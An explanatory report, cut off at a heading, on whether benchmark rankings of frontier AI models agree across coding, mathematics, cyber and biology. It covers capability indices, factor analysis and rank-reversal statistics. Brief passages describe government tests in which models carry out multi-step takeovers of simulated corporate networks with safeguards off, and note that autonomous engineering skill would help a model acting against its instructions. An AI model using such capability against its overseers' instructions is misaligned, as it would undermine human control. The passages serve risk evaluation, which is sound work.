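# Do frontier AI models rank differently by domain? Coding, mathematics, cyber, virology and the case for a single risk ranking

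## What a model ranking is, and what counts as a reversal

A model ranking puts AI models in order by their scores on a set of tests. Buyers use rankings to choose a product. Governments and safety researchers use them too, because the model that leads on a test of hacking or biology may also be the one that could do the most harm in the wrong hands. But the order depends on the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both came out in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on two versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to results on many tests. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points behind Fable 5.1.

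Astra led the general index that month, 166 to 164, but that hardly settles which model was more dangerous. Someone worried about AI agents that write and run software unsupervised would look at the software engineering version, where the other model was ahead. Neither version measures skill at breaking into a network or growing a virus. Whether one ranking can serve for all these hazards, or each needs its own, depends on how often such reversals happen and how many of them are real.

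### The developers and their models

Three American companies hold the top places in late 2026. Each has a model family, the successive models of one developer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives their newest releases, along with one from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Developer | Family | Newest leading models | Released (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude | Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 (verified organisations only) | 9 November |
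| Google | Gemini | Gemini 4 Carbon; Gemini 4 Neon | 10 and 18 November |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen4-Max | 16 November |
| OpenAI | GPT | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic restricts who can use it. A table that lists only Fable therefore leaves out the less guarded version.

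Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index", ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon behind them at 60 and the older Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon and claimed 61 points and third place for it. Epoch AI's index differed slightly, with the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied at about 174 on 26 November (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

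Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that two of these open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Model rankings go out of date quickly, so a ranking without a date is close to useless. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 launches by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

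### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Static benchmarks measure what a model knows by asking it questions and checking the answers. In agentic benchmarks, the model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. For example, AISI's "The Last Ones" requires the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI built the test because real attacks chain dozens of steps together, while even expert-level hacking puzzles test skills one at a time.

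Chaining steps together changes the scores a great deal. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time, another gets it right 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. The two score almost the same on single steps, but over 32 steps the first succeeds in 72% of attempts (0.99^32) and the second in 19% (0.95^32). Real agents can retry, so the true figures would differ, but single-step tests barely measure how well a model retries. A model that is slightly worse at each step but much better at noticing its own mistakes could score lower on the puzzles and still score higher on the network.

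Every agentic test also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget. The budget is usually a cap on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI uses a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks so that results stay comparable over the years. On the simulated networks it allows up to 100 million. AISI acknowledges that the lower cap understates what models can do and finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. The measured gap between two models therefore depends partly on the cap the tester chooses.

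A model's performance varies between attempts, so testers run it repeatedly and report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A newer AISI network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none.

Cases that clear are rare, and elsewhere the way of counting matters. Imagine model A, which solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, and model B, which has a 60% chance on every task. Give each five attempts per task:

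| Rule for counting a task as solved | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over attempts | 50% | 60% |
| At least one success in five | 50% | 99% |
| Success in all five | 50% | 8% |

An accountant wants success in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis scores its spreadsheet test that way, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI claims 62.5% on it for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who loses little by trying again needs only one success, so the middle row is often the relevant one for hazards.

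Refusals can also distort a ranking. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add filters that block them, so a test that counts refusals as wrong answers gives a low score to a model that refuses often, whatever its ability. This mainly affects the subjects where the ranking matters most for safety. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with cyber safeguards that, by its own account, also restrict some legitimate security work. AISI avoids the problem on Zero Energy by testing with those safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, warns that the results therefore don't reflect what a member of the public would get.

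### Which domains bear on hazards

A domain is a field of tasks tested together. OpenAI's safety assessment of GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers three domains directly related to hazards. It uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Astra and Sol both reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra reaches "High" for AI self-improvement. So even two models in the same developer's November release tie in two domains and differ in the third.

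Cyber tests measure something close to the harm itself, since a model that can find and exploit a flaw in a simulated network is doing much of what an intruder does. Biology and chemistry tests mostly check whether a model has the knowledge, and can give the laboratory advice, that a would-be weapon maker lacks. A high score there is weaker evidence of danger because somebody would still have to do the physical work. Autonomous work on software and AI research matters because a model that can do long engineering projects alone could speed up the building of its successors and leave people less time to check them. The same skills would help a model that acted against its instructions.

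The comparison includes mathematics, though it is not itself a hazard, because general indices include mathematics tests, so a model can climb a general ranking by getting better at proofs. Mathematics is also a useful control because there is no safety reason for a model to refuse an algebra problem, which removes refusals as a source of distortion.

Some people think that mathematical and dangerous skills rise together. Parekh summarises an argument by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that cybersecurity expertise and breakthrough mathematics both emerged as OpenAI's underlying models got better at predicting text. If that holds in general, a lead in mathematics should be a fair guide to a lead in cyber. But the evidence comes from one developer's models, and Pachocki concedes that each company measures prediction on its own data, so the numbers don't allow the clean comparison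 between companies that a ranking of rival models needs.

### Rank reversals

Write sᵢ(A) for the score of model A in domain i. Models A and B show a rank reversal between domains i and j when

sᵢ(A) > sᵢ(B) and sⱼ(B) > sⱼ(A).

The definition compares scores only within a domain, so it doesn't matter that one test reports index points and another a percentage.

The order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 reversed between domains, which fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that most generations of Claude had done better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores predicted. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

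Rankings can also reverse between types of task within a single domain, such as science. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis's test of agentic scientific research, while Fable 5.2 led its test of physics reasoning. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported a similar split between the previous pair. Astra won the agentic science test by 64.6% to 52.6% but lost Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, by 57.2% to 65.0%.

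Reversals over time need more care because a released model normally stays the same. Model families change order when a developer's newer model replaces its older one in the ranking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* records one such reversal in November, when Fable 5.2, with a score of 65, passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index. Sometimes, however, one name covers several versions of a model. AISI found that a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had completed before.

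### When to believe a reversal

Many reversals would disappear if somebody reran the tests. A reversal is resolved when the gap between the two models in each domain is larger than sampling error and test conditions could produce. If Astra's lead in mathematics is that large but Fable's lead in software engineering is not, we know that Astra is better at mathematics but not which model is better at software engineering.

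For a pass rate p over n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least 30 points nearly one time in five. The gap on Zero Energy, 12 out of 12 against none, is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

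Tests that cover many domains have the same problem, but it is harder to see. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, or about 19 per domain if they are spread evenly. If a model solves half of 19 tasks, its score has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so only large gaps within a domain deserve much trust.

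The reversal between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 should be checked against the 90% uncertainty intervals that Epoch AI computes for its domain scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* requires a minimum of two benchmarks per domain. With so few, one unusual result can change a score substantially, so a three-point lead may not be reliable.

Running more attempts doesn't correct for a difference in test conditions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, as IBTimes UK notes, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks make up 7% of the test, enough to move an average by several points.

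### How far two rankings agree

Counting reversals pair by pair gets unwieldy with many models. Spearman's rank correlation condenses the agreement between two rankings into one number, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite order). For n models without ties, take each model's difference in rank, d, square it, add up the squares and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

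Here are four invented models:

| Model | Mathematics score | Rank | Cyber score | Rank | d | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 90% | 1 | 40% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| X | 80% | 2 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 70% | 3 | 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 40% | 4 | 10% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6. With n = 4 the denominator is 4 × 15 = 60, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The two rankings agree somewhat, but two of the six possible pairs, W–X and W–Y, reverse.

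Two tests can correlate highly and still rank different models first. If only the top two of four models swap places, ρ is still 0.8, and if only the top two of twenty swap, it is above 0.99. A high ρ is also more likely to arise by chance when the tests compare few models. Four of the 24 possible orders of four models give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would reach that figure one time in six.

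Ranks also don't show how capable a model is in absolute terms. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In a hazardous domain, by contrast, even the fifth-ranked model may already be capable enough to cause serious harm.

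Models can be ranked by capability, meaning what they can do in a test, or by risk, meaning the harm to expect from their use. Risk also depends on safeguards, who has access and how the models behave when nobody is checking.

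## How many benchmarks are reduced to one scale

The best argument for a single ranking is that an AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. One number per model can therefore predict most of its scores fairly well. That number measures general capability, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) attempts to estimate it using 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

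### The formula behind the ECI

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

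| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For the bottom right cell, 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) is about 0.97, and σ(0.97) is about 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. So ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its own difficulty, but barely distinguishes among models far above it, which all score close to 100%, or among those far below it, which all score close to 0%.

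Few models take every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. What makes a common scale possible is that some models take several tests. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Assume for simplicity that both tests have a slope of 0.2. Turning the formula around gives

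C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where p is the score. GPT-5 mini is then 6.3 points above the difficulty of the mock contest and 7.3 points below that of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is 13.6 points harder. Now take a model that has only taken FrontierMath and scored 50%, and another that has only taken the mock contest and also scored 50%. The first is 13.6 points more capable, although the two have no test in common.

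Linking two tests through a single model is unreliable. If GPT-5 mini were unusually good at contest problems, the calculation would exaggerate the gap between the tests. The real index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so individual models' unusual strengths and weaknesses tend to cancel out. They cancel less well if one developer's models supply most of the scores on a test, because a test in that developer's speciality then looks easier than it is.

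The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its predictions. An ECI value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point increase was associated with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines by how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete.

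The current version of the index also estimates its own uncertainty. It allows for more noise on some benchmarks than on others, and for more noise in middling scores than in scores near 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Even so, the intervals are often wider than the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI gave these estimates for three models released in late 2025:

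| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 149.8–156.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |

Nobody should read much into that order.

### How well one number predicts the scores

If capabilities were unrelated, the formula would fit badly, because a model that was good at coding and poor at mathematics would have one capability number that was wrong for both. Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained on average 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

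Those figures describe the data that the formula was fitted to. Predicting other data is a harder test of the index. Ho and colleagues related their capability estimates to METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of METR's models and checking it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. They repeated this with individual benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

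A simpler check is whether benchmarks rank models in the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (its notes on the analysis say 15) and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore correlates with a mathematics test nearly as well as with another coding test, which is hard to explain if coding and mathematics are separate abilities.

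A pair of benchmarks could have as few as five models in common, so chance may strongly affect any single correlation. The median over many pairs is much more reliable.

Pairs of models also change order between tests more often than a correlation of 0.68 might suggest. If scores on two tests follow a joint normal distribution with ordinary correlation r, the share of pairs that reverse is ½ − arcsin(r)/π. The Spearman correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories corresponds to an r of about 0.70, so about 25% of pairs would reverse. For tests from the same category, with a correlation of 0.79, about 20% would. Some of those reversals will be noise. The small difference between the two shares supports the single index, since changing the domain adds only about five percentage points to the share that reverses within a category.

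The choice of benchmarks also affects which developer ranks first. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions. A developer whose models are good at the subjects the collection covers most will do better on the index.

### Why old models make the rankings agree

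These correlations can overstate how closely the tests agree about today's leading models, because models released years apart differ on almost everything. GPT-2 does worse than a 2025 model at coding, mathematics and general knowledge, so including both raises the correlations between tests of those subjects. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and may correlate less with other tests for that reason alone.

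A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that

domain score = general capability + domain deviation,

where the deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 ECI points. If general capability has a standard deviation of s among the models compared, the correlation between two domains is s² / (s² + 9).

| Models compared | Standard deviation of general capability | Correlation between two domains |
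| --- | --- | --- |
| Several years of releases | 15 | 0.96 |
| Models fairly close together | 3 | 0.50 |
| Only near-equals | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The models are equally specialised in all three rows. Only the range of models has changed.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect on real scores. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. For 19 models and five benchmarks, this sum, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis using only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

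This result supports the idea of general capability. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive, so some models were better across the benchmarks than others released around the same time. But subtracting a straight-line trend removes only steady progress. If progress sped up, the 77% still includes some of the effect of release dates.

Krakauer also argues that general capability has come to explain less of the variation between models as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 on. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

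Another part of his argument is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component, he finds an average correlation of −0.24 between what remains of the five benchmarks, and takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the first component weights the five almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary equally, whether or not any model has specialised. It is more interesting that the two harder tests, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, remain positively correlated (0.59), as do school arithmetic and short coding problems (0.53).

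### "Claudiness"

The best-known attempt to find what variation in benchmark scores remains after accounting for general capability is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham. He also used principal component analysis, applying it to the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best score across reasoning settings.

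The method needs a complete table of scores, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others. That may make the general component look somewhat stronger than it is.

The first component captures about half the variance. Its twelve largest weights are all positive and range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest part of FrontierMath). The tests in between cover coding, school mathematics, games and computer-aided design. No single subject dominates, as one would expect if the component reflects general capability.

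The second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data of the same shape. The remaining ones looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | Tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
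| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model that is one standard deviation above average on The Agent Company and one below on FrontierMath Tier 4 gains 0.42 + 0.26 = 0.68 on this component. Burnham first described the pattern as good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague said the pattern was simply Claude, which gave the component its name.

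The five models with the highest values were the October and June 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini, all from OpenAI. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, yet they rank next to each other here, so the component isn't just general capability.

Ho and colleagues saw something similar when they compared actual scores with those their formula predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

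Burnham describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

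The difference matters for a risk ranking. In the deep world, a model's general score should be a fair guide to its ability in a dangerous field that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, that ability depends on whether the developer trained the model for something close to that field, which outsiders usually don't know.

### One factor, three factors or four axes

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks, which accounted for about 66% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

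The ADeLe Team, which promotes its own profile of 18 capabilities as an alternative, attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models differ. If every model in a sample can write grammatical English, that ability won't show up as a factor, however important it is. The same is true of planning a long project if none of the models can do it, and of any ability that no benchmark tests. This explanation is persuasive, and it means that a count of factors based on the models of 2023 may be wrong for those of 2026.

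Model size causes a similar problem to release dates. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor from ordinary factor analysis looks like a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Large models beat small ones on nearly everything. The leading commercial models are presumably all large, so a factor that mostly reflects size would do little to rank them.

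*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the same leaderboard, which covers more than 4,000 models, to compare six possible structures. One had a single general factor. Another, called a bifactor structure, added a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The paper tested how well each structure separated right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the single factor scored 0.90 and the bifactor structure 0.95.

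Six separate factors with no general factor also scored 0.95, but fitted the correlations between benchmarks worst. The general factor is needed to explain why the benchmarks agree, and the specific factors improve predictions on each benchmark. However, many of the AI models are modified copies of a few originals, so there are fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

The most ambitious alternative to the ECI, from August and September 2026, gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. The test-takers are AI models and nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Its developers wanted to include people because most of them find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can produce both orders of difficulty.

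Each benchmark has a difficulty d and puts its own weights w on the four abilities θ. The expected score is

f + (1 − f) × σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d),

where f is the score from guessing, such as 25% on questions with four options. Since the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
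| --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests |

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Here it shares an axis with hard mathematics, while long agentic tasks fall on a separate axis. If that is right, a mathematics ranking may predict hazardous scientific knowledge better than it predicts the ability to work unsupervised.

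Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. To get consistent results, the developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. All ten runs then produced the same four axes, but runs with three axes still differed from one another.

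To compare the versions, the developers estimated how well each would predict a score left out of the data. The four-axis version did better than the one-axis version by about 1,000 units of log probability, with a standard error of 33. Dropping both assumptions reduced the four-axis version's performance by only about 107 units, so most of the gain comes from the extra axes.

That gain might have little to do with differences between AI models. The extra axes were added to accommodate people, whom a single scale fits badly. The published comparisons all include the human groups, so they can't settle this directly. But for the roughly 50 human scores alone to produce the gain, each would have to contribute about 20 units, which means being nearly 500 million times as probable under four axes as under one. That is hard to believe, because the one-axis version can treat a benchmark as noisy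 when some scores don't fit.

The human groups could still contribute indirectly, because once the one-axis version treats ARC-AGI as noisy to accommodate them, its predictions for AI models on ARC-AGI get worse too. However, four of the ten runs placed the human groups quite differently on the agentic axis without changing the results for leading AI models. Burnham's analysis included no people and found only a borderline second component. So AI models probably do differ along more than one dimension, but we can't infer by how much from the 1,000 units. We could find out by fitting both versions to AI models alone.

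### How often close models change places

Even small deviations from general capability matter when two models are close. Take the earlier assumption that a domain score is general capability plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 3. Let model A lead model B by Δ points in general capability. In any one domain the gap between them is Δ plus the difference between two deviations, which has a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.24. So A leads in that domain with probability

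p = Φ(Δ / 4.24),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models reverse between two domains if A leads in one and B in the other, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

With a lead of one point, p is 0.593 and the chance of a reversal is 48%. With a lead of ten points, p is 0.991 and the chance is 2%. Ten points is about the distance between OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, which Epoch AI puts at 136.6 and 147.1 and which came out seven months apart. The result depends on the assumed deviation:

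| Lead in general capability | Deviation of 1 | Deviation of 3 | Deviation of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 36% | 48% | 49% |
| 3 points | 3% | 36% | 45% |
| 5 points | under 0.1% | 21% | 36% |
| 10 points | about 0% | 2% | 14% |

These are chances of a true reversal. Test noise would add false ones.

The figure of 3 looks like the right order of magnitude, though it may be somewhat high. Estimating it properly would take general and domain scores for many models, but Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 allows a rough check. Astra was four points above its general score in mathematics and two below it in software engineering, and Fable 5.1 was three above its general score in software engineering. The root mean square of those three deviations is 3.1. They are probably larger than usual because they come from an article about two models that had diverged. Epoch AI, for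 example, found gaps of a point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in mathematics. Measurement error also inflates such deviations.

At a deviation of 3, Astra's two-point general lead over Fable 5.1 implies a 43% chance that their order reverses between any two domains, so the reversal that occurred was not unusual.

The assumption that deviations are independent is also doubtful. Claudiness suggests that models that are strong in agentic work tend to be weaker in hard mathematics. If a model's deviations in two domains had a correlation of −0.5, two models with equal general capability would switch order between those domains 67% of the time, instead of 50% if the deviations were independent. Models would switch order less often between domains that draw on the same skills.

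Two models are more likely to change order between domains as more domains are added. With four independent domains and a deviation of 3, the order differs between domains 85% of the time for models one point apart and 4% of the time for models ten points apart.

Models with nearly the same ECI can differ widely on individual benchmarks, as Epoch AI's page on Claude Opus 4.7 shows. Opus 4.7 has an ECI of 157, and a Google DeepMind model released on 19 February 2026 has 156. Opus 4.7 scores higher on two software tests, SWE-bench Verified (83% to 76%) and MirrorCode (43% to 9%). The Google model scores higher on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall (74% to 52%), and on chess puzzles (51% to 41%).

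A large gap in general capability is more reassuring, but only for general-purpose models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, such a model would be almost impossible, but someone could still build one for biology. It might rank near the bottom in general capability while leading the only ranking that matters for biological risk.

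## Agentic coding and long tasks against hard mathematics

The most often mentioned difference between the two leading developers is that Anthropic's models are better at software and OpenAI's at mathematics. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for each domain, and several organisations have tested both companies' best models on hard problems in each. A large and lasting difference between domains should appear in this comparison, if there is one.

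### How Epoch AI builds a domain-specific index

To calculate a domain-specific ECI, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index fixed and refits only the model's capability, using scores from that domain alone. It chooses the capability value that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty against extreme values.

Take two invented mathematics tests with a slope of 0.2 and difficulties of 150 and 165, and a model whose general ECI is 155.

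| | Easier test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at a capability of 155 | 73% | 12% |
| Expected score at a capability of 160 | 88% | 27% |
| The model's actual score | 88% | 27% |

The model's Math-ECI is 160, which means it does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Its own general ECI is 155 because it does worse on other tests. These scores compare the model with other AI models, so a high Math-ECI doesn't mean that mathematics is easier for the model than coding in any human sense.

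Epoch AI then rescales each index to the same fixed points as the general one, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are therefore 20 points apart in mathematics, in software engineering and in general, however much AI improved at each between their releases. So we can't use the indices to compare how fast the domains are advancing, but we can use them to see whether a model family's score in one domain has moved from below its general score to above it.

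Rescaling can't change which of two models is ahead within a domain, so it can't create a rank reversal. But it affects whether a model seems to do better or worse in a domain than its general score suggests. If GPT-5 was unusually good at mathematics for its level, it would still get 150 on both scales, and a model with the same general capability but ordinary mathematical ability would get a Math-ECI below 150. Some of Claude's apparent weakness in mathematics may therefore reflect GPT-5's strength, because GPT-5 was the least Claude-like model in Burnham's analysis of benchmark scores.

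The uncertainty intervals also need careful interpretation when a model has few test results. Epoch AI computes them by repeatedly drawing a random sample, with replacement, from the model's results in the domain. With only two results, a quarter of the samples contain just the first and a quarter just the second. If one test implies a capability of 160 and the other 170, the 90% interval will cover at least that range.

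### Claude's profile

Epoch AI reported on 15 May 2026 that Claude does better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than its general scores predict. This compares Claude with itself rather than with other models. A model with a general ECI of 170 and a Math-ECI of 167 underperforms at mathematics relative to its general score, but it still beats a rival at mathematics that scores 164 on both. So a model family can keep the same relative strengths and weaknesses for years while its rank in mathematics goes up and down with each release.

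Epoch AI's *AI in math* still gives the clearest domain values for top models. Its values from 16 September put GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. The general index has changed since then. After Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reported index scores of 173.4 for Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in second place.

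### Hard mathematics

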